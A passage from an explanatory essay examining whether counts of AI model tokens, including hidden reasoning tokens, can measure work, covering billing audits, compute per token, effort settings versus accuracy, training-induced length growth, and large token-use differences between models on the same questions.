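- In *CoIn* (2025), the provider gives a third party numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The third party checks how many there are and whether their content is relevant to the answer. This caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests.
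- *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates from the prompt and the answer how long the reasoning should have been.
- In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model itself needs only about 70 queries to identify a provider that misreports.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, showed that such audits can't guarantee a count when their evidence comes from the provider. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, therefore tie each charge to the computation behind it. Either secure hardware certifies what the model ran, or the provider supplies a cryptographic proof. With signed receipts, their system added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which is small enough for ordinary use. Providers can leave the slower proofs until someone requests an audit.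 Customers can't introduce the system without the provider's cooperation.

All of this work concerns what a dishonest provider could do. Playcode found no padding in input token counts, which customers can check. It sent paid requests to three GPT models, and the billed input tokens exactly matched its own count with OpenAI's public tokenizer. Customers have no equivalent check for hidden reasoning tokens.

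### Computation per token

Even an accurate token count is a poor measure of how much computing a model did. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and, at two operations per active parameter, uses about 16 billion operations per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 6 to 37 times as many. That range is wide because GPT-5's size is uncertain, not because the computation varies from one token to the next.

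Longer texts need more arithmetic per token. Through a process called attention, the model compares each token with the tokens before it, so the work of reading a text grows faster than its length. Aun and colleagues give a formula for this, which for a model that always looks back over the whole text reduces to:

operations = 2NT + dLT²

Here T is the number of tokens, N the number of active parameters, L the number of layers and d the width of the attention calculation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the second term adds less than 2% to the total. At about 120,000 tokens the two terms are equal, so the average token takes twice as much arithmetic as one in a short prompt.

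When a model generates text, moving data usually costs more time than arithmetic. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with the saved keys and values for that conversation. It can fetch the parameters once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time. The cost of one token is then:

cost = W/n + K

W is the size of the parameters in memory, n is the number of requests the chip handles at once, and K is the size of the saved keys and values for one request. Aun and colleagues calculate that on one graphics card running Llama 3.1 8B, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the card handles a single request as when it handles 70. The model, hardware and text length are the same in both cases.

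From this they prove that no meter can simultaneously add up across requests, ignore other customers' traffic and match the true cost exactly. Suppose fetching the parameters costs W = 10 units, each token adds K = 1 unit, and ten customers each want one token. If the chip handles the requests together, it fetches the parameters once, for a total of 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 units. If it handles them one at a time, the total is 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 units. A meter that ignores other traffic gives the same reading in both cases, so at least one reading is wrong.

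### What a conversion factor can correct

Tokenizer differences are the easiest to correct. Anyone who has the text can recount it with a single tokenizer, as OpenRouter does, or count characters or bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that comparisons between tokenizers need a unit based on the text itself. Using a single conversion factor for each model is cruder, because the right factor depends on what the model reads and writes. In Playcode's tests, Anthropic's new tokenizer produced 34% more tokens from English prose but about the same number from Chinese.

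No fixed factor can correct for replay, because the ten-step agent reads 19 tokens for each one it generates and the 20-step version reads 33. But a company with detailed usage records doesn't need one, because it can separate new input, cached input and output, and count only the kind it cares about.

Differences in computing can also be corrected, but only by whoever runs the hardware. Aun and colleagues designed a unit that weights tokens by model and context length, and tested it in a simulation with four models and five customers. When they charged by plain token count, the most overcharged customer paid 7.4 times as much for the same computing as the most undercharged. That ratio fell to 2.4 with their unit, and to 1.06 when they adjusted the bill for how busy each chip had been.

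With hidden reasoning, however, customers can't verify the token count, so they have no reliable number to multiply. Outsiders have a similar problem with published totals. Google's 980 trillion tokens a month covers several models, many languages and an unknown mix of new text, replay and reasoning, so nobody outside the company can make any of these corrections.

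## When a model writes more reasoning without doing more work

Even with a common tokenizer and perfect usage records, converting tokens into workers would depend on the fourth premise, that a unit of work takes about the same number of tokens at any reasoning effort. Giving one model the same questions at several effort settings tests this premise directly. The tokenizer and the task don't change, so if the extra tokens represent extra work, the results should improve accordingly.

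### Where longer reasoning helps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to generate intermediate results as tokens and use them to produce later ones, which is why longer reasoning tends to raise accuracy on hard problems.

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging pendulums. The models had to work out which outside controls caused the changes at each of six steps, and an answer counted only if all six were right. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered the same 200 questions at three effort settings.

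| Reasoning effort | Reasoning tokens per question | Correct | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 472 | 59.5% | |
| Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% | 9,900 |
| High | 3,287 | 74.0% | 29,600 |

At high effort, the model used seven times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort and got 148 questions right instead of 119. Each step up in effort multiplied the tokens by about 2.6 and raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. By Epoch AI's method, a company that switched all its agents from low to high effort could seem to have seven times as many digital workers, while getting a quarter more correct answers.

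Even if the 29 additional questions were the hardest and would take a person longer too, the company pays for high effort on every question, including those the model already got right at low effort.

The returns don't always shrink this quickly. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the kind of large data-analysis tasks companies have, reports that Claude and GPT-6 models improved with every increase in effort, with diminishing returns only for Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol. The last step, from high to extra-high, still added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra's overall score also rose with each higher effort setting, as its cost rose from $0.82 to $3.26 per task.

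The wording of a problem can change how much accuracy a model gains from extra reasoning tokens. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems and on equivalent versions of them. On the largest original problems, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high increased reasoning token use by 48% and accuracy from 85% to 94%. On the equivalent versions, it increased token use by 125%, but accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 65%.

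For agents, a higher effort setting can even reduce the total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which the model had to learn unfamiliar games by playing them. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Maximum effort probably cost less because more reasoning before each move prevented many pointless moves. When the software kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the score was at least 96.7% at every setting. On the games the model solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with its reasoning preserved.

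### Easy questions and falling accuracy

On easy questions, a model can write far more reasoning without getting more answers right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, typically in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At low effort, Google's Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens per question and got 96.9% right. At its highest setting, it used 9,852 and got 96.8% right. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, roughly 500 tokens a minute, those averages convert to about a minute and a half and 20 minutes of human work per question.

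Other models did benefit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 32 reasoning tokens to 6,340, and its accuracy rose from 79.3% to 91.7%. Some of the benefit is greater consistency, which a single attempt doesn't reveal. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate rose from 74.3% to 92.4% as its average reasoning went from 14 tokens to 204. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so everyday easy questions probably leave less room for improvement.

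The benefit of more reasoning also depends on what the model is missing. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but on questions about images it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a more extreme case with GPT-5.5 on 85 visual questions. The highest reasoning setting cost nearly 100 times as much per question as no reasoning, and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. The paper's explanation is that the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, and more reasoning can't replace that evidence.

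Strong models also gain little from more reasoning on tasks they already do well. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 got 95% right at low effort and 95.6% at the highest, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points.

Accuracy can also fall at higher effort settings. On the *CaveBench* questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 15.5% right at low effort and 8% at high. On *Argo-Bench*, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high, partly because it can hold less text at once than the other models and longer reasoning uses up the space sooner. All 65 runs that ran out of space were Qwen's.

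Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied such declines systematically. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering, and inverse scaling means that results get worse as it increases. In one task, they told models that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers asked for more. Its reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions.

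Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers also tested the models without setting a reasoning length, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When the fruit question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The drop didn't appear when the researchers requested longer reasoning, so confusion may have caused R1's long answers rather than resulted from them.

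Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce these failures, and accuracy did not fall on standard arithmetic tests. Their results therefore can't show how common such declines are, and the models they used have since been replaced. But the newer results for Gemini and Qwen show that the problem persists.

### The Reasoning Tax

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models across many kinds of task. The paper, from August 2026, covers 151 combinations of a model and a benchmark, on seven benchmarks. It rates each comparison with a marginal score:

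score = accuracy gain in percentage points ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

The token counts include the reasoning and the answer but not the input. If reasoning adds five points and uses five times as many tokens, the score is 1, which Wani and colleagues treat as breaking even. A negative score means the reasoning model was less accurate.

Average scores were above 1 for competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench) and following detailed instructions (IFBench). They were low for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task matters more than its difficulty. In mathematics and programming, each step limits what can follow, so working through the steps helps, but reasoning doesn't reliably supply a fact the model doesn't know.

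They also calculated a marginal score for moving to a higher effort setting. Dividing the change in accuracy by that score gives the increase in tokens, shown here in the fourth column.

| Model and step | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Tokens multiplied by about | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | AIME 2025 | +2.3 points | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 points | 5.9 | 0.26 |
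| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | LiveCodeBench | −0.5 points | 3.3 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra-high | GPQA Diamond | +0.3 points | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 points | 2.7 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 points | 1.6 | 1.53 |

The changes in accuracy are small enough that some may be noise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so DeepSeek's drop in accuracy there is about three questions. The increases in tokens are much larger, and a token count would reflect them.

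The score's break-even point of 1 is a convention, as the paper acknowledges, since an extra point of accuracy is worth more in medicine than in sorting email. The score also depends on the non-reasoning model. If that model already gets 90% right, reasoning can add at most ten points, and if its answers are very short, any reasoning is a large increase in length by comparison. Part of the gap between mathematics and general knowledge may therefore come from the baselines rather than the tasks.

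Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and they also argue that reasoning can be much cheaper on a company's own hardware. The marginal score doesn't depend on that argument, because it uses no prices. They found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the reasoning models' total cost. Most of the output tokens a company counts are therefore likely to be reasoning tokens, which have the least stable connection to results.

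### How training lengthens reasoning

Some of the extra length comes from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers often get longer as training continues, and many researchers took this as a sign that the models were learning to think more deeply.

A widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Leaving out the terms that limit how far the model can change at once, the training maximises:

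(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ rᵢₜAᵢ

G is the number of answers, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio rᵢₜ is the model's current probability of writing token t of answer i, divided by its probability of writing that token when it produced the answer.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues showed that the term 1/|oᵢ| introduces a bias. Suppose two wrong answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. The term divides the same penalty among all the tokens of an answer, so each token receives −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and over time the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, training encourages short ones more than long ones.

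Liu and colleagues removed the term, along with another that rescales the advantages. Wrong answers then stopped getting longer, and accuracy stayed about the same. Longer reasoning does help on hard problems, so not all growth in length is an artefact. Most companies don't publish how they train their current models, so outsiders can't tell how much of today's hidden reasoning comes from a bias like this.

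Developers can also reverse the growth by penalising length. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) changed GRPO to discourage tokens that they judged redundant once an answer exceeded a length limit. On four sets of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen originally averaged 6,252 tokens per answer and got 61.9% right. After the new training, it averaged 1,476 tokens and got 62.7% right. A second variant, which adjusted the reward for each token, averaged 2,313 tokens and got 68.3% right.

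The improvement in accuracy may come partly from the test, which limited answers to 8,192 tokens. On the AIME problems, the original model averaged 7,737 tokens, so it probably hit the limit on many of them before it could finish. Shorter reasoning also made some models less accurate. The smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B used 64% fewer tokens under the first variant but lost 3.5 points of accuracy.

Qwen, though, used 76% fewer tokens on the same problems after retraining, with no loss of accuracy. If a company counted its digital workers by tokens, it would seem to lose about three quarters of them by switching to the new version.

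### Separating useful tokens from idle ones

If some reasoning tokens contribute more than others, a better measure might count only the useful ones. Zeng and colleagues identify these by how confident the model was in each token. They take the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token, subtract the average for the whole answer and divide by the standard deviation. A positive value means the model was more confident in that token than its average for the answer. They then look for the core of the answer in the stretches of text where these values are highest.

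In one example, the model wrote "Wait" several times. The first, 54 tokens into the reasoning, had a value of +0.47 and led the model to identify its misreading of the problem. Another, at token 1,273, had a value of −4.13, and there the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, adding about 700 tokens. Among answers from two Qwen models, those with the largest share of high-confidence tokens were more accurate than those with the smallest share and used 57% fewer tokens.

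However, a model can be very confident about a stock phrase that adds nothing and unsure about the unexpected idea that solves the problem. Easy problems also tend to produce confident, short and correct answers, which could explain much of the pattern.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, instead looks at how the model arrives at each token. A model passes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next one. The researchers calculate what the model would predict if it stopped after each layer, and compare this with its final prediction. In many cases the prediction settles early. If it settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers, they call the predicted token a deep-thinking token. In an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The prediction tends to settle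 early for words such as "and", and late for a number after an equals sign.

The researchers took 25 answers to each question from eight model configurations on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and calculated how closely that share correlated with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for the total number of tokens, so longer answers were usually less accurate. The main exception was the larger OpenAI model at low effort, whose longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. That fits the idea that extra tokens help most when a model is writing few of them.

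These correlations look stronger than they are because each is based on only five group averages. Hard questions lead to longer answers and more mistakes, so the negative correlation doesn't show that length causes errors. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in logic puzzles and attributed it mainly to difficulty. It also rated how efficiently each piece of reasoning led to its conclusion and found almost no correlation between that rating and the number of tokens (−0.05).

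A practical test by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. A common way to improve accuracy is to generate many answers and take a majority vote. They started 48 answers to each question, checked the first 50 tokens of each for deep thinking, and finished only the half that showed the most. On AIME 2025 this gave 94.7% accuracy with about 155,000 tokens per question, against 92.7% with 308,000 for a vote among all 48. Abandoning any half of the answers would save about as many tokens, but accuracy depended on which half they kept. A vote among the shortest half reached only 87.3%.

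Deep-thinking tokens are therefore useful for choosing among answers but hard to use for accounting. Counting them requires access to the model's layers, which customers of commercial models don't have. A model can also use deep-thinking tokens on a problem and still get it wrong.

### Filler tokens and latent reasoning

Counting useful tokens also assumes that a model's computation takes place in meaningful text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this with a small model trained on problems such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. When the model wrote a row of dots before answering, it solved problems that it couldn't solve reliably when it had to answer immediately.

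The dots carry no information, but the model runs another pass through its layers for each one. It can use these passes to test different combinations and draw on the results when it answers. Unlike written reasoning, dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, so they help only with work that the model can do in parallel. The researchers also found that models needed special training to use the dots, and commercial models of the time gained nothing from such filler.

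That has since changed. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a meaningless sequence of numbers came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. An auditor who removed every token without readable content would therefore sometimes remove tokens that had helped.

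Latent reasoning is the opposite case, in which a model computes without writing. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a version called Coconut. Normally a model turns its internal state into a token, then reads that token to continue. Coconut skips the token and feeds the internal state back into the model as the next input. On a set of logic problems, six such steps replaced about 40 tokens of written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97%. On school mathematics problems, written reasoning was more accurate, at 42.9% against 34.1%.

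Looped transformers apply a similar idea by passing each token through the same layers several times. The usual estimate of two operations per active parameter for each token is then too low, because the model reuses its parameters on every pass. The developer Thinking Machines released one such model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra, so this design still performs far below the best models.

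The best models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra can do tasks that take people about 30 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach that level around the end of the decade. The 30-minute estimate is rough because their tests included few long tasks. But by Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens on half an hour's worth of software work, while a model that answers at once would add almost nothing to a token total.

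## How much models differ in tokens spent on the same problem

In one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four at random. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers match, and the grand prize if all four do. Contestants must find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 match at least two of her numbers and one matches all four, so the probability is 1 in 115.

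Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave this question to two models, and both solved it this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many. The paper's text reports 562 reasoning tokens for GPT-5.2 and a 20-fold gap, but its breakdown of the two responses shows that 562 is the length of GPT-5.2's visible answer. Gemini's visible answer was almost the same length, at 586 tokens.

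At Epoch AI's rate of roughly 500 tokens per minute of human thought, GPT-5.2's token count equals about one minute of work and Gemini 3 Flash's equals 23 minutes. Differences between tokenizers on English text are far too small to explain this gap.

### Eight models on the same questions

The lottery question is an extreme example, but Chen and colleagues found large gaps between models across 11,872 questions. The first version of their study, from March 2026, tested eight models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles and factual questions. Seven of the models reasoned before answering, and their individual totals on the same questions ranged from 17 million to 209 million reasoning tokens, a 12-fold difference.

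The table divides each model's reasoning tokens by the number of questions, for four of the models and five of the task sets.

| Task set | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 6,500 | 5,400 | 10,800 | 16,600 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3,400 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 55,400 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 600 | 610 | 2,700 | 23,800 |
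| ArenaHard (open-ended chat) | 1,500 | 1,400 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,100 | 310 | 7,000 | 1,200 |

Gemini 3 Flash used 40 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro, 16 times as many on programming, 2.6 times as many on AIME and about the same number on SimpleQA. Converting one model's token count into another's would therefore require a separate factor for each pair of models and each kind of task.

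Models also differ in which tasks use the most tokens. GPT-5.2 used about six times as many tokens on a competition problem as on a factual question, roughly as expected if token use rises with difficulty. But Gemini 3 Flash used more on a general-knowledge question than on a competition problem.

### When the cheaper model costs more

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in how these gaps affect customers' bills. They defined a model's list price as its price per million input tokens plus its price per million output tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's list price is $3.50, 78% lower than GPT-5.2's $15.75. Yet answering all the questions cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2.

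Chen and colleagues compared every pair of models on every task set, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. They revised the study in May 2026, adding agent tasks that brought the number of task sets to 12, and the share rose to 32%. In that version, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher.

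Both versions report reversals of up to 28-fold. The largest is on MMLU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a higher list price, cost $8. But the researchers ran Haiku with reasoning switched off, so this compares a model that reasons at length with one that hardly reasons. Haiku also appears in 25 of the 55 reversals in the first version. Without it, the share of comparisons that are reversals falls from 21.8% to 15.9%, and the largest reversal is 8.9-fold, on SimpleQA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 and Claude Opus 4.6, which has twice the list price, cost $41.

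The researchers recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free, to check whether reasoning caused the reversals. The average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Visible answers differ much less in length than reasoning does, so without the reasoning tokens, the models' cost ranking mostly matches their ranking by list price.

For agents, the number of turns also matters. The revised study divides the cost difference between models among its possible causes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause its average effect. Reasoning tokens and the number of turns were the main contributors, and one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. With replay, ten times as many turns can mean up to a hundred times as much rereading.

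The study has a serious limitation as a comparison of work. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a follow-up on effort settings, points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, while the Gemini models reasoned at a level that users couldn't change. Some of the models that used few tokens may also have got more questions wrong. This problem affects the totals but not the lottery question, where both answers were right.

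### The same model on the same question

A model's token count also varies between runs on the same question. Chen and colleagues ran three of the models six times on each of the 60 AIME questions. GPT-5 Mini had the largest gap on a single question, using 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in its longest run as in its shortest. The largest ratio was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The standard deviation between runs averaged 38% of the mean for GPT-5 Mini, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash.

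The same model can spend different numbers of tokens on the same problem because it picks each token partly at random. An early choice can lead to shorter or longer reasoning, and the model may or may not recheck its result at the end.

The researchers also tried to predict what a question would cost before sending it. Guessing each model's average cost gave an average error of 3.98 cents, and using the question's length reduced that only to 3.94 cents. Using the costs of the five most similar earlier questions reduced it to 3.06 cents, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro even this method explained almost none of the variation. The researchers tested only simple methods, so a better one may exist, but no method can predict the random part of the cost.

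Random variation matters much less for a company's daily token total than for a single task, where its effect is large. If token use on each of 1,000 independent tasks varies by 38%, the total varies by only about 1.2%. Differences between models don't cancel out, because a model that uses many tokens on one general-knowledge question will usually use many on the next thousand.

### Open and closed models

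In 2025 Nous Research found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, which are available only through a provider. The gap was widest on questions that needed no reasoning, such as naming the capital of Australia. All the models answered these correctly, but they used hundreds of tokens on average, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many as the closed models that used the fewest.

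When Nous Research asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek R1's reasoning gave the answer at once, then used more tokens to double-check it and discuss whether the question was for a school assignment and whether to add that Brazil is in the southern hemisphere. The reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and gave the answer.

Token counts also differed widely on a competition problem, where R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The task was to find the largest number of apples on any of six trees, given that the numbers rise in equal steps, the largest is double the smallest, and the total is 990. If the step is d, the numbers run from 5d to 10d and add up to 45d, so d is 22 and the largest is 220. In the example that Nous Research published, R1 reached 220 and then continued for another 30 lines before giving the same answer.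 By contrast, gpt-oss-120b wrote in sentence fragments and checked its result once.

Openness can't be the cause, since gpt-oss-120b is an open model. Nous Research suggests that closed providers train their models for brevity to cut running costs, while developers of open models may care more about benchmark scores.

Familiarity also affected token use on logic puzzles. Models used far fewer tokens on famous puzzles in their original form than on altered versions, and they used the most on a version with no solution, trying one approach after another before giving up. But when Nous Research altered the numbers in two competition problems, token use hardly changed. The study had only about 20 questions and excluded problems that might have needed more than 30,000 tokens, so its exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the gap.

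*OckBench* reports a larger test that also compares accuracy. On its 200 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 25,492 tokens and got 43.5% right. GPT-5.2 at low effort averaged 5,003 tokens and got 41.5% right, so DeepSeek used about five times as many tokens for similar accuracy. At high effort, GPT-5.2 averaged 19,541 tokens, still fewer than DeepSeek, and got 66% right.

The fivefold gap is probably larger than the gap on ordinary problems, because the researchers selected problems to expose differences between models. They kept problems that models solved in 10% to 90% of attempts, then chose the 200 with the greatest variation in token use.

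*OckBench* also found that smaller models can use more tokens than larger ones. DeepSeek released two small models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The one with 7 billion parameters averaged 41,415 tokens, while the one with 14 billion averaged 13,211 and was more accurate. A company that switched from the larger model to the smaller one would use about three times as many tokens on the same problems.

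Models also differed in how their token counts changed with difficulty. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini wrote more as the problems got harder. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 20,000 tokens on most problems, regardless of difficulty, but reached the maximum the test allowed on the last few. Gemini 3 Flash reached that limit on roughly a quarter of the problems. If it also did so on some of Chen and colleagues' questions, a minority of very long attempts could account for much of its large total.

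### A 20-fold gap with missing tokens

The largest gap between leading models comes from an engineering benchmark. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tested six models on 293 thermodynamics problems, running each model three times at its highest reasoning setting. The hardest 82 problems require a full analysis of a power plant or refrigeration cycle, with 15 to 60 numerical results each. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 53,000 tokens per problem and scored 93.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer than 3,000 and scored 87.5%. That is about 566 tokens per percentage point for Opus and 29 for Gemini, a 20-fold gap.

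This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results for the same two models, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used more reasoning tokens than Opus on all nine task sets and nearly four times as many in total. Gemini averaged 10,800 reasoning tokens on AIME problems, which have a single number as their answer.

The likely explanation is that Düzkar counted reasoning tokens only where the provider's interface exposed them. If Gemini's hidden reasoning was left out, its 3,000 tokens are mostly the visible answer, and counting the reasoning would largely close the 20-fold gap or even reverse it. Opus may also have reasoned for longer at its highest setting than it did in Chen and colleagues' tests, so part of the gap could be real.

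Düzkar also found only a weak correlation between tokens and accuracy, 0.07 on the easiest problems and 0.29 on the hardest. Missing tokens would distort these figures too. But the *OckBench* results, which include reasoning tokens, also show that models that generate more tokens don't always score higher. Kimi K2 Thinking generated the most tokens of any model on the main *OckBench* leaderboard, 41,746 per problem, and got 52.5% right, while Gemini 3 Pro generated half as many and got 72% right.

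### Completion, correctness and length

Dividing correct answers by tokens seems a natural way to combine the two, but it can give the same result for very different models. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore split this ratio into three parts:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness given completion ÷ average length

The completion rate is the share of attempts in which the model finishes before it reaches the token limit. Correctness given completion is the share of finished attempts that are right. The average length counts all output tokens in all attempts, finished or not.

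The researchers tested 25 models on logic puzzles called CogniLoad. Each puzzle introduces several people, then lists up to 250 changes, such as a new taste in music for everyone who is wearing green socks, and finally asks about one person. Two models had nearly the same efficiency:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 100% | 77% |
| Correctness given completion | 21% | 97% |
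| Average output tokens | 3,949 | 14,416 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, finished every puzzle but usually got the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly always right when it finished, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens and ran out of them before finishing almost a quarter of the puzzles. For each million output tokens, both models would produce about 52 or 53 correct answers, but Qwen would also produce about 200 wrong ones, compared with two for Gemini.

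A higher token limit would let Gemini finish more puzzles, whereas Qwen needs to reason better. Kaiser and colleagues limited the puzzle and response to 32,768 tokens combined because one of the models could not handle more. Gemini's completion rate therefore partly reflects that limit.

The same split helps interpret simpler comparisons. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same overall accuracy, 76% and 75%, but o4-mini used 6,232 tokens per puzzle and so was 2.3 times as efficient. When it finished a puzzle, o4-mini was right less often than Gemini (78% of the time), but it finished more of them (98%).

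Kaiser and colleagues also tried to measure tokens against a defined amount of work. For each puzzle, they counted the conditions a solver has to check and the changes that apply to the person in question. The 25 models averaged between 14 and 127 tokens per unit of this work, a ninefold range. GPT-5 used 24 and OpenAI's o3 used 20. The model with the lowest figure got only 6% of the puzzles right, so using few tokens per unit does not in itself make a model better.

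Each of the 25 models used fewer tokens per unit of work on larger puzzles than on smaller ones, so scaling up a model's token count from short puzzles would overestimate its count on long ones. Epoch AI extrapolated similarly when it multiplied the tokens for a one-hour task by eight, although for agents, rereading may push the error in the other direction.

Models that are efficient on one benchmark tend to be efficient on others. The researchers ranked 14 open models by correct answers per token on four benchmarks, and the correlations between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.88. But converting tokens into work would also require the ratios between models to stay the same across tasks, and in Chen and colleagues' data they clearly don't. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that their units of work can't be compared across benchmarks, because a step in an arithmetic problem is not the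 same as a condition in a logic puzzle.

### Changes between model generations

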